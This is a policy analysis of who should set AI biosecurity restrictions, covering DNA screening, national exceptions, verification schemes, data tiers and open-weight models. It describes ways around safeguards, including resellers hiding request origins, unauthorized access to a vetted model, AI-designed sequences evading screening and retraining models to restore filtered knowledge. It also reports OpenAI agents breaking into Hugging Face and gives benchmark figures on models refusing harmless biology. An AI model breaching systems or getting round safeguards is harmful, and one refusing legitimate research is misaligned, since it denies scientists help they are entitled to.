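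In practice, screening of DNA orders is not known to be very effective. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point, but warn that screening has often depended on an order's similarity to a known hazard. AI can design sequences that work like a known hazard but look different, and in one set of tests every AI system beat the median expert at evading screening. Some laboratories also have machines that make DNA on site, so they can get it without ordering it. The US government has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of a *Science* article.

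Screening has the same cross-border problem as AI, because a buyer can look for the least careful seller. It would therefore need its own common minimum standard. Anthropic supports stronger screening in addition to restrictions on its models, and using both makes sense while each has known gaps. But as screening improves, the case for blocking biology questions weakens, and companies should loosen their hazard criteria accordingly.

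### A common minimum, and who should write it

If AI gives substantial help towards making a contagious weapon, the risk of harm across borders justifies a minimum restriction on every supplier capable of providing that help. No country should be free to offer it to anyone who asks, however useful it might be at home. People in every country have an interest in this, whether or not they use the models.

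The argument supports much narrower restrictions than those now in place. It is strongest for restricting help with making a virus more transmissible. It is weaker for toxins, which do not spread from person to person, so the harm from an accident would mostly stay in the country that allowed the work. Yet Fable 5 restricts toxicology as well as virology. The argument also does not support blocking harmless questions, and under it countries could still set different rules on matters that pose little danger to their neighbours.

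US companies have good practical reasons to restrict their own models while no common rule exists. They control the models, can change a classifier in weeks, and see attempts at misuse that governments do not, whereas negotiating a treaty would take years. But these reasons do not mean that the companies should write the worldwide minimum or have lasting authority over people abroad.

A company's incentives also do not match the world's interests. It loses sales when it blocks a harmless request, and it could lose its reputation if someone used its model in an attack. But it would bear little of the harm if a pandemic occurred, or if its restrictions kept a laboratory in Brazil from developing a treatment. Its restrictions could be too lax or too strict, depending on which pressure is stronger at the time. A worldwide minimum would also have to apply to Chinese competitors, and an American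 company cannot impose its criteria on them.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* also describes biological risks as unusually dangerous, because they replicate themselves and favour the attacker. But it calls for common tests, meaningful access for independent evaluators, and a national standard that keeps advanced capabilities from unverified users, rather than leaving these decisions largely to the companies. These proposals would reduce the companies' discretion, but they are addressed to US policymakers, so a scientist in Kenya would gain no say.

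Some of the necessary expertise exists elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will try to speed up medical research and stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. A lab that got up to two-thirds of its money from the companies would not be an ideal judge of their rules, but it could give other governments evidence from outside the companies.

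A body that counted everyone's gains and losses would reject both decisions in the invented calculations. A US company that sincerely tried to do the same might also reject them. But it would have to estimate the 40 units that researchers abroad lose under its rule, and those researchers have no formal way to tell it that the estimate is wrong.

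## Hazard criteria set locally

Locally set criteria would give part of the decision about AI restrictions to people who know the harm the restrictions do in their own country. How much would change depends on which part they are given.

### What could be decided locally

If a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for how hazardous it seems and blocks everything above 0.5, a country could ask to change the list of hazards, for instance by removing dengue diagnosis. It could also ask for a higher threshold, such as 0.7. Or it could leave the criteria alone and ask to decide which of its scientists count as verified, or to grant exceptions that let a named laboratory ask about a named subject for a limited time.

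Changing the threshold is easiest for the company because it alters one number, but it is also the crudest option. A question about treating plague and one about making plague harder to treat might both score 0.6, and a threshold above that would let both through. Changing the list can separate them if the classifier can tell them apart. Verification and exceptions help only people who can prove who they are.

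A company could make any of these changes to a classifier, because it runs the classifier on its own servers and knows which account sent each request. None of them would restore knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data.

Further training can sometimes give a model an ability it lacks because data were left out of its original training. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how some of its authors did this with Evo 2, a DNA model trained without viruses that infect animals and plants. After they trained it further on viruses that infect people, it became better at predicting sequences from such viruses that it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. An institute in Uganda could presumably do the same with cassava viruses if it had the data, computing power and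 expertise, but only because Evo 2's parameters are public.

### Classifiers that apply a written policy

With Anthropic's method, separate rules for one country would require another classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announces two open-weight models that avoid this. They take a written policy and a piece of content, and return a judgment with their reasoning. Whoever runs the model can rewrite the policy without retraining it. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that a change takes hours instead of weeks. According to Mozilla.ai's developer guide, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the developer supplies the policy as text and the reply ends in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

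OpenAI uses a similar internal tool for biology. A small, fast classifier flags content that might be relevant, and a slower reasoning model then classifies it using a detailed set of categories. A company with this kind of system could keep a separate policy for each country and select which one to apply based on the user's account.

OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform this method, and in some launches safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power. Applying several policies at once is also hard. In an internal OpenAI test that counted a result as correct only if it was right under every policy, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, Maginative reports.

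Those scores understate how accurate the models are on each policy, because errors accumulate across policies. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, gets all five right only 59% of the time. But a company that combined a worldwide minimum with a national list would need both judgments to be right. It would be safer to enforce the minimum with a dedicated classifier and use the more flexible classifier only for national rules.

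A tool like this also gives local institutions less control than it seems to. A hospital in Antananarivo that built a service on Claude could add gpt-oss-safeguard to block more than Anthropic does. The hospital could not unblock anything, because Anthropic's classifier would still check every request. With a hosted model, a local policy can loosen a restriction only if the company agrees to apply that policy.

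### A common minimum with national exceptions

A minimum set of restrictions would apply worldwide, and no country could waive it. It would block help such as advice on making a virus more transmissible. The company's own criteria would apply by default to everything else, and each country could ask for exceptions or additions. For example, one national biosafety authority might ask to exempt the diagnosis and treatment of endemic diseases, and another might ask to add a pathogen that threatens its livestock.

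Under this design, the virologist in Taiwan would have an official to write to. Taiwan's health authorities could ask OpenAI to exempt questions about the physiology of infected cells and present evidence that such questions are routine. But unless OpenAI had to respond by a deadline and give reasons for a refusal, the authorities would have little more say than the virologist has now.

### Letting institutions vouch for users

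Two proposals from early 2026 deal with who should check users and how. Both concern specialized biological models, such as those that design proteins, but a company could apply the same methods to a chatbot.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, bases its checks on the tool's risk and the kind of access. It requires fewer checks for hosted use than for downloads, because a host can monitor use only on its own servers.

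| Risk of the tool | To download the full model | To use it on the host's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | No checks | No checks |
| Low | Contact details and a link to a relevant institution or group | No checks |
| Medium | Also firmer proof of identity, a place in the scientific community and a reason for access | Contact details and a link to a relevant institution or group |
| High | Also a specific project, which the host verifies | Also firmer proof of identity, a place in the scientific community and a reason for access |

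Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, "particularly in the Global South". They suggest that hosts accept a reasonable explanation from someone who has no publications or well-known employer. One of their interviewees wanted applications judged by a person rather than an automated check, and another participant wanted free or cheap access for all legitimate users. Hosting also helps poorer laboratories because they do not need powerful computers of their own.

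Of the year's three main proposals on access, only this one discusses poorer countries at any length. But all 30 listed participants appear to work for organizations based in the United States or Europe, and developers and hosts would still make the decisions. A virologist at an unfamiliar university would have a better chance to make their case, but only to the host.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes moving more of the checking to institutions. It follows the rules that require banks to identify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions. A researcher would apply through their institution, which would confirm who they are and what they want to do. The model's host would keep a list of institutions it trusts to confirm this. The host would also screen what the model produces and compare each person's use over time with their declared purpose.

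Suppose a scientist who has declared that they work on flu vaccines generates proteins that resemble those of a flu virus. The system would flag the proteins, and a reviewer would clear them. The same proteins would get a closer review if the scientist had claimed to be studying mitochondria. This approach would help scientists in regions with endemic disease, because an alarming subject would no longer be enough to block them.

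Feldman and colleagues do not discuss poorer countries, and several details of their proposal would put institutions there at a disadvantage. They suggest judging whether an institution is trustworthy by signs such as a biosafety committee, federally funded research and an existing relationship with the host. A university in Ghana may well have the committee, but it is much less likely to have the others. Hosts would also share lists of the people and institutions they had cut off, so one host's mistake could get a university cut off by all of them. Each host would handle its own appeals. In a country with only one or two research universities, a single revocation could cut off much of the country's science.

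Their scheme does allow an institution to sponsor outsiders. The journal version, *Know your scientist* (2026), adds that small companies could pay a third party to vouch for them. A national academy or a regional body such as the Africa CDC could vouch for district laboratories and colleges unknown to US companies, if hosts agreed to add it to their lists.

### Restricting data by level

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes controlling the data that developers use to train biological models. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 includes the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants. Level 4 covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading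 immunity.

In the companion paper, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that at level 1 the data provider manage access and keep logs. At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a secure computing environment and could take out only results that someone had checked. The rules would apply only to newly created data. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude are not the concern.

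Bloomfield and colleagues want nearly the opposite of local criteria. Their rules would leave "little room for local, subjective decisions", so that similar cases get similar treatment. An independent US board would write the American rules, and other countries with significant biological research would adopt similar ones to stop people moving work to wherever the rules are loosest. In return, researchers would get guaranteed deadlines for decisions and appeals to a neutral body, neither of which users of AI models have now.

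Bloomfield and colleagues accept that secure environments are expensive and ask the US Congress to pay for one that small laboratories can use, but they do not say how poorer countries would cover the expense. A laboratory in Nigeria would need another sponsor. If it recorded which variants of Lassa virus cause worse disease, it would create restricted data and might have to meet costly conditions before sharing its own results. One suggested safeguard would flag users who open data while in an unexpected country, which could easily flag a Nigerian scientist working abroad.

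### A plague laboratory under three arrangements

The following case is invented, and the timings are guesses. A technician at a district laboratory in Madagascar has samples from four people with fever and painful swellings. A rapid test for plague is positive for two of them, but the microscope slides do not match those results. She asks a US company's model how to interpret the results, how to pack the samples safely for the national laboratory, and which relatives need preventive antibiotics. Three days later she reports that bacteria from one patient seem to survive a standard antibiotic, and asks how to confirm this and what to give instead. These are all ordinary medical questions, but the last resembles a dangerous question about how to make plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

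*Under a uniform rule*, staff in California made the decision months ago, and the classifier applies it within seconds. The classifier may well allow the early questions, since companies have loosened their rules on interpreting laboratory results. If it blocks the question about resistance, a weaker model may answer, and the technician may not notice a mistake. Nobody in Madagascar can change the outcome. The technician can complain to the company, but it has no deadline for replying.

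*Under a national exception*, the health ministry has persuaded the company to exempt the diagnosis, treatment and tracing of plague for users in Madagascar. Securing the exception might have taken months, but she now gets help within seconds and needs no credentials. The question about resistance is still a problem if the ministry forgot to mention resistance testing, or if the classifier misclassifies a treatment question as an engineering one. A ministry that wanted to keep an outbreak quiet could also withdraw the exception.

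Under delegated verification, the national reference laboratory vouches for the district laboratory. If it did so before the outbreak, the technician's account already has looser safeguards and she probably gets all her answers immediately. If not, somebody has to check the district laboratory and the company has to change the account. This could take a few days, or weeks if the only official who can approve it is away dealing with the outbreak. A colleague could share the password or misuse the account. If the company then stopped trusting the national laboratory, every district laboratory it had vouched for would lose access.

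An exception for the routine questions, combined with verification for the question about resistance, would serve her best. The exception works for people who have never registered with anyone, while verification establishes who the user is, which helps to settle what the resistance question means. Neither would have to allow help with making the bacteria resistant.

Relaxing the criteria during outbreaks would be of limited help. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their data controls for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary on the proposal, calls the conflict between tiered access and rapid sharing "a genuine tension". The proposal's levels cover only viral data, so data on plague, a bacterial disease, would be unrestricted anyway. A company with a similar rule for chatbots would probably wait for officials to declare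 an outbreak. Officials usually wait for laboratory results, which the technician needs help to produce.

### Objections to local control

**People can fake their location and identity.** Resellers already route requests through other countries to hide where the requests come from. Vetting can fail too. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) mentions reports that people gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, although Anthropic had offered it only to vetted partners.

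An exception based on location should therefore cover only help that would do little harm if everyone had it. But the company could then allow that help everywhere, which would be simpler and fairer, and seems right for most questions about diagnosing plague. National exceptions are still useful where a classifier cannot separate harmless questions from risky ones and most of the harmless ones come from a few countries. Anything more dangerous needs verification that is hard to fake. Hardware keys, which Bloomfield and colleagues recommend from level 2 upwards, are one example, because a stolen password is no use without the physical key.

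**Countries may compete by loosening their criteria.** A government could attract biotechnology companies by approving every applicant, much as some countries attract shipowners with lenient rules. A third party that earned a fee for each company it vouched for would have a similar incentive. A worldwide minimum standard would limit the damage, and Feldman and colleagues propose cutting off institutions that repeatedly vouch for problematic users.

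That penalty could also make honest institutions too cautious. A university that vouches for an unknown technician takes a risk and gains almost nothing, so it may refuse. A host could reduce this problem by penalizing institutions for careless checks, but not for every user who misuses their access.

**Governments may use local control to censor.** A government could declare that case numbers in an embarrassing outbreak are a biosecurity hazard. In China, only government bodies may already release major biosecurity information. Letting governments loosen a company's criteria but never tighten them would guard against this, but a US company would then be overruling elected governments that had good reasons for extra restrictions. It might be better for companies to accept added restrictions only for specific pathogens and methods, and to publish each one with the name of the authority that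 requested it.

Verification can put scientists at risk by giving a government a record of which subjects each of them asks about. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation. A university or regional body would often be a safer verifier than a ministry, although governments can pressure universities too.

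The hardest objection to locally set hazard criteria to answer is that many states lack the staff. Masisi, Amougou and colleagues (2026), in *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, report that African countries have few trained inspectors and divide responsibility between agencies that often work separately. The Africa CDC's certification covers physical laboratories and has no training track for auditing AI-assisted biological design. The national AI strategies of Nigeria and Kenya do not cover AI-assisted biology either.

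The number of staff a country would need depends heavily on the task. If 400 laboratories wanted access and checking each one took three hours a year, the work would take 1,200 hours, less than one full-time job. If officials also reviewed individual blocked requests, and 2,000 users each had five a month, then at 15 minutes per request the reviews would take 30,000 hours a year, or about 18 full-time jobs. These figures are invented, but if they are roughly right, a small agency could vouch for laboratories and write a list of exceptions, while the company would have to keep judging individual requests.

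Masisi and colleagues favour adding AI to existing biosafety reviews and training key staff, and they suggest that the African Union and the Africa CDC develop guidance and model policies for member states to share. A shared list of exceptions for endemic diseases would fit that approach. Delay also has drawbacks, since *Beyond Training* reports that African health systems are already using AI for outbreak detection and clinical decisions, often before anyone has set rules for it.

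### Existing arrangements

None of the three proposals cites a government or company that already lets a country set an AI model's hazard criteria for biology. The precedents they cite divide responsibility in other ways. Feldman and colleagues point to the US select agents programme, in which the government sets the rules and each registered laboratory manages day-to-day access. That division works partly because the government can inspect and punish the laboratories. Neither Anthropic nor a foreign ministry has such power over the other.

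Two organizations outside the AI companies, neither of which represents a country, have started to help decide who gets access. Carter and Butchello report that Microsoft worked with IBBIS, a biosecurity organization in Geneva, on tiered access to the data and tools from a study of how AI designs can evade DNA screening. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform that gives broad and equitable access to its biological AI tools.

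A company could test local criteria on a small scale by agreeing with the Africa CDC on exceptions for questions about diagnosing and treating plague, then applying them in two or three countries for a year. It could then publish how many harmless questions the exceptions allowed that the classifier would otherwise have blocked, and how many requests from elsewhere used the exceptions by giving a false location.

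## Open-weight models as a way around the restrictions

A laboratory needs the company's consent to set its own criteria for a hosted model, but not for an open-weight model it has downloaded. It can run the downloaded model without Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers, accounts or country lists, and a government order like the one of June 2026 cannot switch off its copy. However, the copy keeps any gaps and behaviors the developer trained into it, and few laboratories own a computer that can run the best open-weight models.

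### What a small laboratory would pay

An open-weight model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters. A computer has to hold nearly all of them in fast memory to answer at a useful speed, so the cost of running the model depends mainly on its size. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 750 billion parameters, according to GuidePoint Security's *AI export controls fail their first real test*. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a compressed version that stores each parameter in one byte. That version takes up about 750 gigabytes. CAISI ran it on Nvidia data-centre chips, including the H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory. A laboratory would therefore need at least six H200s, and cloud companies usually rent them in servers of eight.

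Smaller models need much less memory. In August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. It designed the larger one to fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one to run on a computer with 16 gigabytes.

The table compares four options for a laboratory that uses AI for 160 hours a month. The hosted price of five cents comes from the Birmingham comparison, where it was the cost of DeepSeek's report on saponin. The other prices are assumptions, and rental rates change quickly.

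| Option | Price used | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Small gpt-oss model on the laboratory's own desktop | $2,000 for a computer that lasts three years | about $56, plus electricity |
| Large gpt-oss model on one rented chip | $3 an hour | $480 |
| GLM-5.2 on a rented server with eight chips | $3 an hour for each chip | $3,840 |
| Large open-weight model through a hosted service | 5 cents for each of 500 reports | $25 |

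Hosting is cheap because many customers share the same chips. At these prices, renting its own server would cost a laboratory less only if it produced more than 75,000 reports a month. But with a hosted service, a supplier can again read the questions, add a filter or close the account. The laboratory is still better off than with Claude or ChatGPT, because it can switch between several companies that can host the same open-weight model.

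A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records abroad could run a small model on its own computer. The answers would be weaker than those of the best current models, though small models may soon reach that level. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

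Institutions could also share a server. Renting the eight-chip server around the clock would cost about $17,500 a month, or $175 per laboratory if 100 shared it, not including maintenance staff. A national academy or regional body could organize this more easily than a single department.

### How far behind the open models are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The gap has averaged 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch estimated a lag of about three months, so open models seem to be improving at about the same rate as closed ones.

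CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, on which GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But on that index Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 51, so a short lag can still leave a large difference in ability.

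*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them sometimes use outside hosts that may serve a degraded version of an open model.

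The lag also varies by subject. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months, while the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts it at four to seven months, down from between six and ten in earlier tests.

There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological tasks. CAISI tested models on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-style problems in physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 got 74.5% right, GPT-5.5 79.0%, Opus 4.8 79.5% and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview 83.0%. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

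CAISI ran those tests with the US companies' outer safeguards switched off. Those safeguards are on for ordinary users, so a biologist comparing GLM-5.2 with the public version of Opus 4.8 might find the open model more useful than would be expected from the scores.

OpenAI reported in 2025 that the larger gpt-oss model did nearly as well as its o3 model on HealthBench, a test of conversations about health, and better than GPT-4o. Penda Health used GPT-4o in its Kenyan clinics, so a clinic that wanted similar help from a downloadable model could probably get it, although nobody has tested gpt-oss on Penda's patients.

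Many biologists need specialized tools more than a chatbot, and some of the best of these are open. Teran lists Boltz-2 and OpenFold, which predict protein structures, and RFdiffusion3, which designs new proteins. These tools are hard to use without programming skill, but a capable open-weight model could write much of the code. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same programming and multi-step tasks as the closed models. Teran also warns that companies increasingly train the strongest biological tools on private data that outside laboratories cannot download.

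### How they handle harmless biology

Switching to an open-weight model helps a blocked researcher only if the new model answers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open and closed models on 141 protein-design requests, making each request five times. The requests came in groups of three that set the same task for different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and one from a toxin or an agent under the strictest controls. A harmless request might ask for a protein that binds to EGFR, a common target of cancer drugs.

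Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the test, publishes the results. The table shows how often some of the models refused the harmless requests.

| Model | Developer's country | Open weights? | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | China | Yes | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | No | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | No | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | United States | No | 4% |
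| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | Yes | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | Yes | 0% |

The developer's country did not predict how often a model refused, although the test included only one European model. Kimi K2.6 refused harmless requests even more often than Claude did. Weidener and colleagues reached the models through online services, so the host's filter may explain some of Kimi's refusals, and a downloaded copy might behave differently. Kimi K3, the successor to K2.6, answered the Birmingham question about saponin well. A laboratory would have to test the exact version it planned to use.

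DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 answered the harmless requests because they answered almost everything, including requests the team thought every model should refuse. They showed no ability to tell legitimate biology from dangerous biology.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* suggests another reason a downloaded model might help. The closed models it tested refused between 7% and 74% of routine research tasks, and most of the refusals came from filters on the companies' servers. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%. A model on a laboratory's own computer has no such filter unless the laboratory adds one. The benchmark didn't test any open-weight models, so it doesn't show how many of those tasks they would complete.

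These refusal rates seem to conflict with SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which reports that almost every model answered almost every harmless question and that the lowest score was 75%. The results probably differ because the harmless questions in *BioTIER* are more basic than the routine research tasks, which often contain words such as "pathogen". A student would therefore gain little by switching to an open-weight model, but a scientist working in virology or toxicology could gain a lot.

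### Who uses open-weight models

The best international figures are for DeepSeek. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of each country's AI market in late 2025, and *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (ClickOrlando, 2026) gives figures for more countries.

| Place | DeepSeek's estimated market share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
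| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | 25% |
| Syria | 23% |
| Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger | 11% to 14% |

DeepSeek's market shares in the African countries are high by international standards, but few people there use AI. iAfrica reports that fewer than 8% of working-age adults in Uganda and Ethiopia do. If DeepSeek's market share roughly equals its share of AI users, about 1% of working-age adults in those two countries use it.

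US services face restrictions in Cuba, so it is not representative of the rest of Latin America. Within Asia, DeepSeek dominates in China but has very few users in South Korea, where people already have alternatives that suit them.

Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's spread to a free chatbot that needs no credit card, promotion by partners such as Huawei, and the absence of US services in some countries. DeepSeek is also the default chatbot on many Chinese-made phones. None of these reasons concerns biology, so the figures on its use do not show that people are choosing it to avoid US companies' biology restrictions.

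Microsoft's figures also don't show that people are running models themselves. They measure use of DeepSeek's product, which for most people is a chatbot on the company's own servers. A user in Kampala who chooses it over ChatGPT depends on a company in Hangzhou instead of one in San Francisco.

### Rules that come with the download

OpenAI said in 2025 that it had filtered hazardous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material out of the training data for gpt-oss. A virologist in Taiwan who downloads gpt-oss to avoid OpenAI's classifier is therefore still affected by OpenAI's choice of what to filter. As with other companies' filters, outsiders do not know exactly what OpenAI removed, and OpenAI cannot add the missing material to copies people have already downloaded.

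OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests. When the model does answer one, the filtering may make the answer poor, and a legitimate virologist asking about the same viruses may get equally poor answers.

A laboratory could fill some of the gaps in an open-weight model by training it further, as researchers did with Evo 2. But the laboratories with the strongest complaint about the restrictions are the least likely to have the resources to do this.

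Chinese models are subject to different rules. China's 2023 regulations on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that endangers national security or undermines national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers are to check that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. According to Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited by The Next Web, Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in cybersecurity or biology.

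Studies find effects of this kind in the models' answers. Pan and Xu, cited by Weidener and colleagues, found that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than other models do. Juan Lavista Ferres, chief data scientist of Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, says that DeepSeek answers political questions very differently from American models. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026) gives Z.ai's GLM-5 a score of 0 out of 100 for resisting false accounts of history, but 96 for resisting uses such as propaganda and surveillance. The history test covers events in several countries, so the zero is not a measure of Chinese censorship alone.

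Political rules could affect a model's answers when a public health student asks how Chinese officials handled the first weeks of COVID-19, or where the virus came from. None of these studies tested such questions. The rules should not affect answers about the acidity of an infected cell, but someone who relies on a Chinese model for epidemiology should compare its answers with another source, especially on outbreaks in China.

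Users can change these rules too. In 2025 the US company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A hospital could run it alongside a downloaded model and write all the rules itself.

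A laboratory that has downloaded an open-weight model may not be able to download later versions. Teran reports that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the best-known open models, may be moving towards closed releases to increase its profits. A laboratory could keep using the version it had, but that version would fall further behind newer models each month.

### European scientists and public models

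The European scientists who spoke to Science|Business after the June suspension disagreed about how urgently to switch. Marcel Salathé recommended that every researcher "very proactively explore alternatives", while Mattias Björnmalm warned against overreacting.

Antoine Bosselut was more concerned with the practical difficulty of using Chinese models. Scientists can run them on local computers, which lowers the risk of a shutdown. But he said they were generally less capable than the American ones unless users paired them with fiddly custom tools, and "Most scientists do not have the time." That may be less true now, since Bosselut was speaking in June and Cloutier and colleagues assessed GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 more favourably in August.

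Sabine Leonelli, who studies the use of AI in science at the Technical University of Munich, objected to US models even when they are available. She argued that they are opaque, that their developers had no independent scientific input, and that universities should spend the money from their US contracts building their own models. Better access to Claude would not resolve her objection, because scientists cannot fully explain a model's results unless they can find out what it learned.

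The Swiss model Apertus comes closest to what Leonelli wants. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it with its training data and methods in September 2025. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages. A virologist could in principle check whether the data includes papers on a particular virus, which is impossible with gpt-oss. But the larger version has 70 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GLM-5.2, so it is unlikely to match the leading models on hard research problems.

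Mistral is Europe's main commercial alternative. Its Large 3 model answered every harmless request in the test by Weidener and colleagues, but Science|Business reports that the company's recent models have fallen behind in performance.

Organizations in the Global South have mostly adapted existing models. The Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health made UlizaLlama by training Meta's open-weight Llama further on Swahili text, for a messaging service that advises pregnant women and new mothers. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence has led development of Latam-GPT, a general model for Latin America that is also based on Llama. Starting from an American model saves a lot of money, and the new developers choose the languages and the rules. But they inherit any gaps in Llama's training data unless they can fill them themselves.

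### Whether developers should release the weights

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall a model after its release. A hospital can replace the model's safeguards with its own policy, but other users can remove them and put nothing in their place.

Supporters of open release accept that risk because they think defenders gain more than attackers do. Their best example comes from cybersecurity. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in July 2026, safeguards prevented leading US models from helping with the investigation. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more.

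As in the virologist's complaint, a filter blocked someone with a good reason to ask. But Delangue's argument applies less well to biology. A programmer can fix a software flaw and send the correction to every computer within days, whereas a new vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and delivery. Countries with weak health systems would probably wait longest for it.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI opposes the release of models with dangerous capabilities. He says that even in cybersecurity, hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as criminal groups, which can change tactics in a week. Anthropic also names safety as its main worry about open weights, though it has a commercial interest in discouraging free competitors. Withholding these models keeps scientists abroad dependent on companies that decide what they may ask. It also works only if nearly every capable developer agrees. The United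 States could stop its own companies from releasing weights, but not Z.ai. The White House's voluntary framework for testing models reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

SecureBio points out that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if people can freely download a permissive model that is only four months behind. Governments could respond by restricting open models more, and Axios reports that the Trump administration seems to be considering how. The same fact could also justify loosening restrictions on closed models, at least for help that open models already provide. The better response depends partly on how much either kind of model actually helps an attacker, which the trials have not settled.

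Developers can also delay a release. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of safety evaluation with chosen security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A two-week delay may give people enough time to repair some software, but it would barely help them prepare for a biological threat.

Others would release the weights after filtering the training data. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments suggest that filtering can keep hazardous knowledge out of a model even when people try to put it back. Filtering would work better alongside the data controls that Bloomfield and colleagues propose, because without them someone could download a filtered model and train it on the missing data. Axios reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed these controls. Supporters of filtering accept that the model will be worse at some legitimate virology for everyone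 who downloads it.

How much worse a filtered model is at biology depends on how narrow the filter is. *BioTIER* sorts biology into three groups. It recommends leaving the most dangerous topics, such as ways to obtain live high-risk pathogens, out of the training data. It would make dual-use methods, such as general techniques for engineering viruses, available only to verified scientists. It recommends that models always answer questions about related but safe biology.

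A company that hosts its model can apply all three rules because it can check who is asking. The developer of a downloadable model cannot check who uses it, so it has to give the dual-use methods to everybody or to nobody. A cautious developer would filter those methods out. The model would then be of little use to the scientists who lose most under the present restrictions, because they work largely on those methods. They would still need a company or an institution to verify them.
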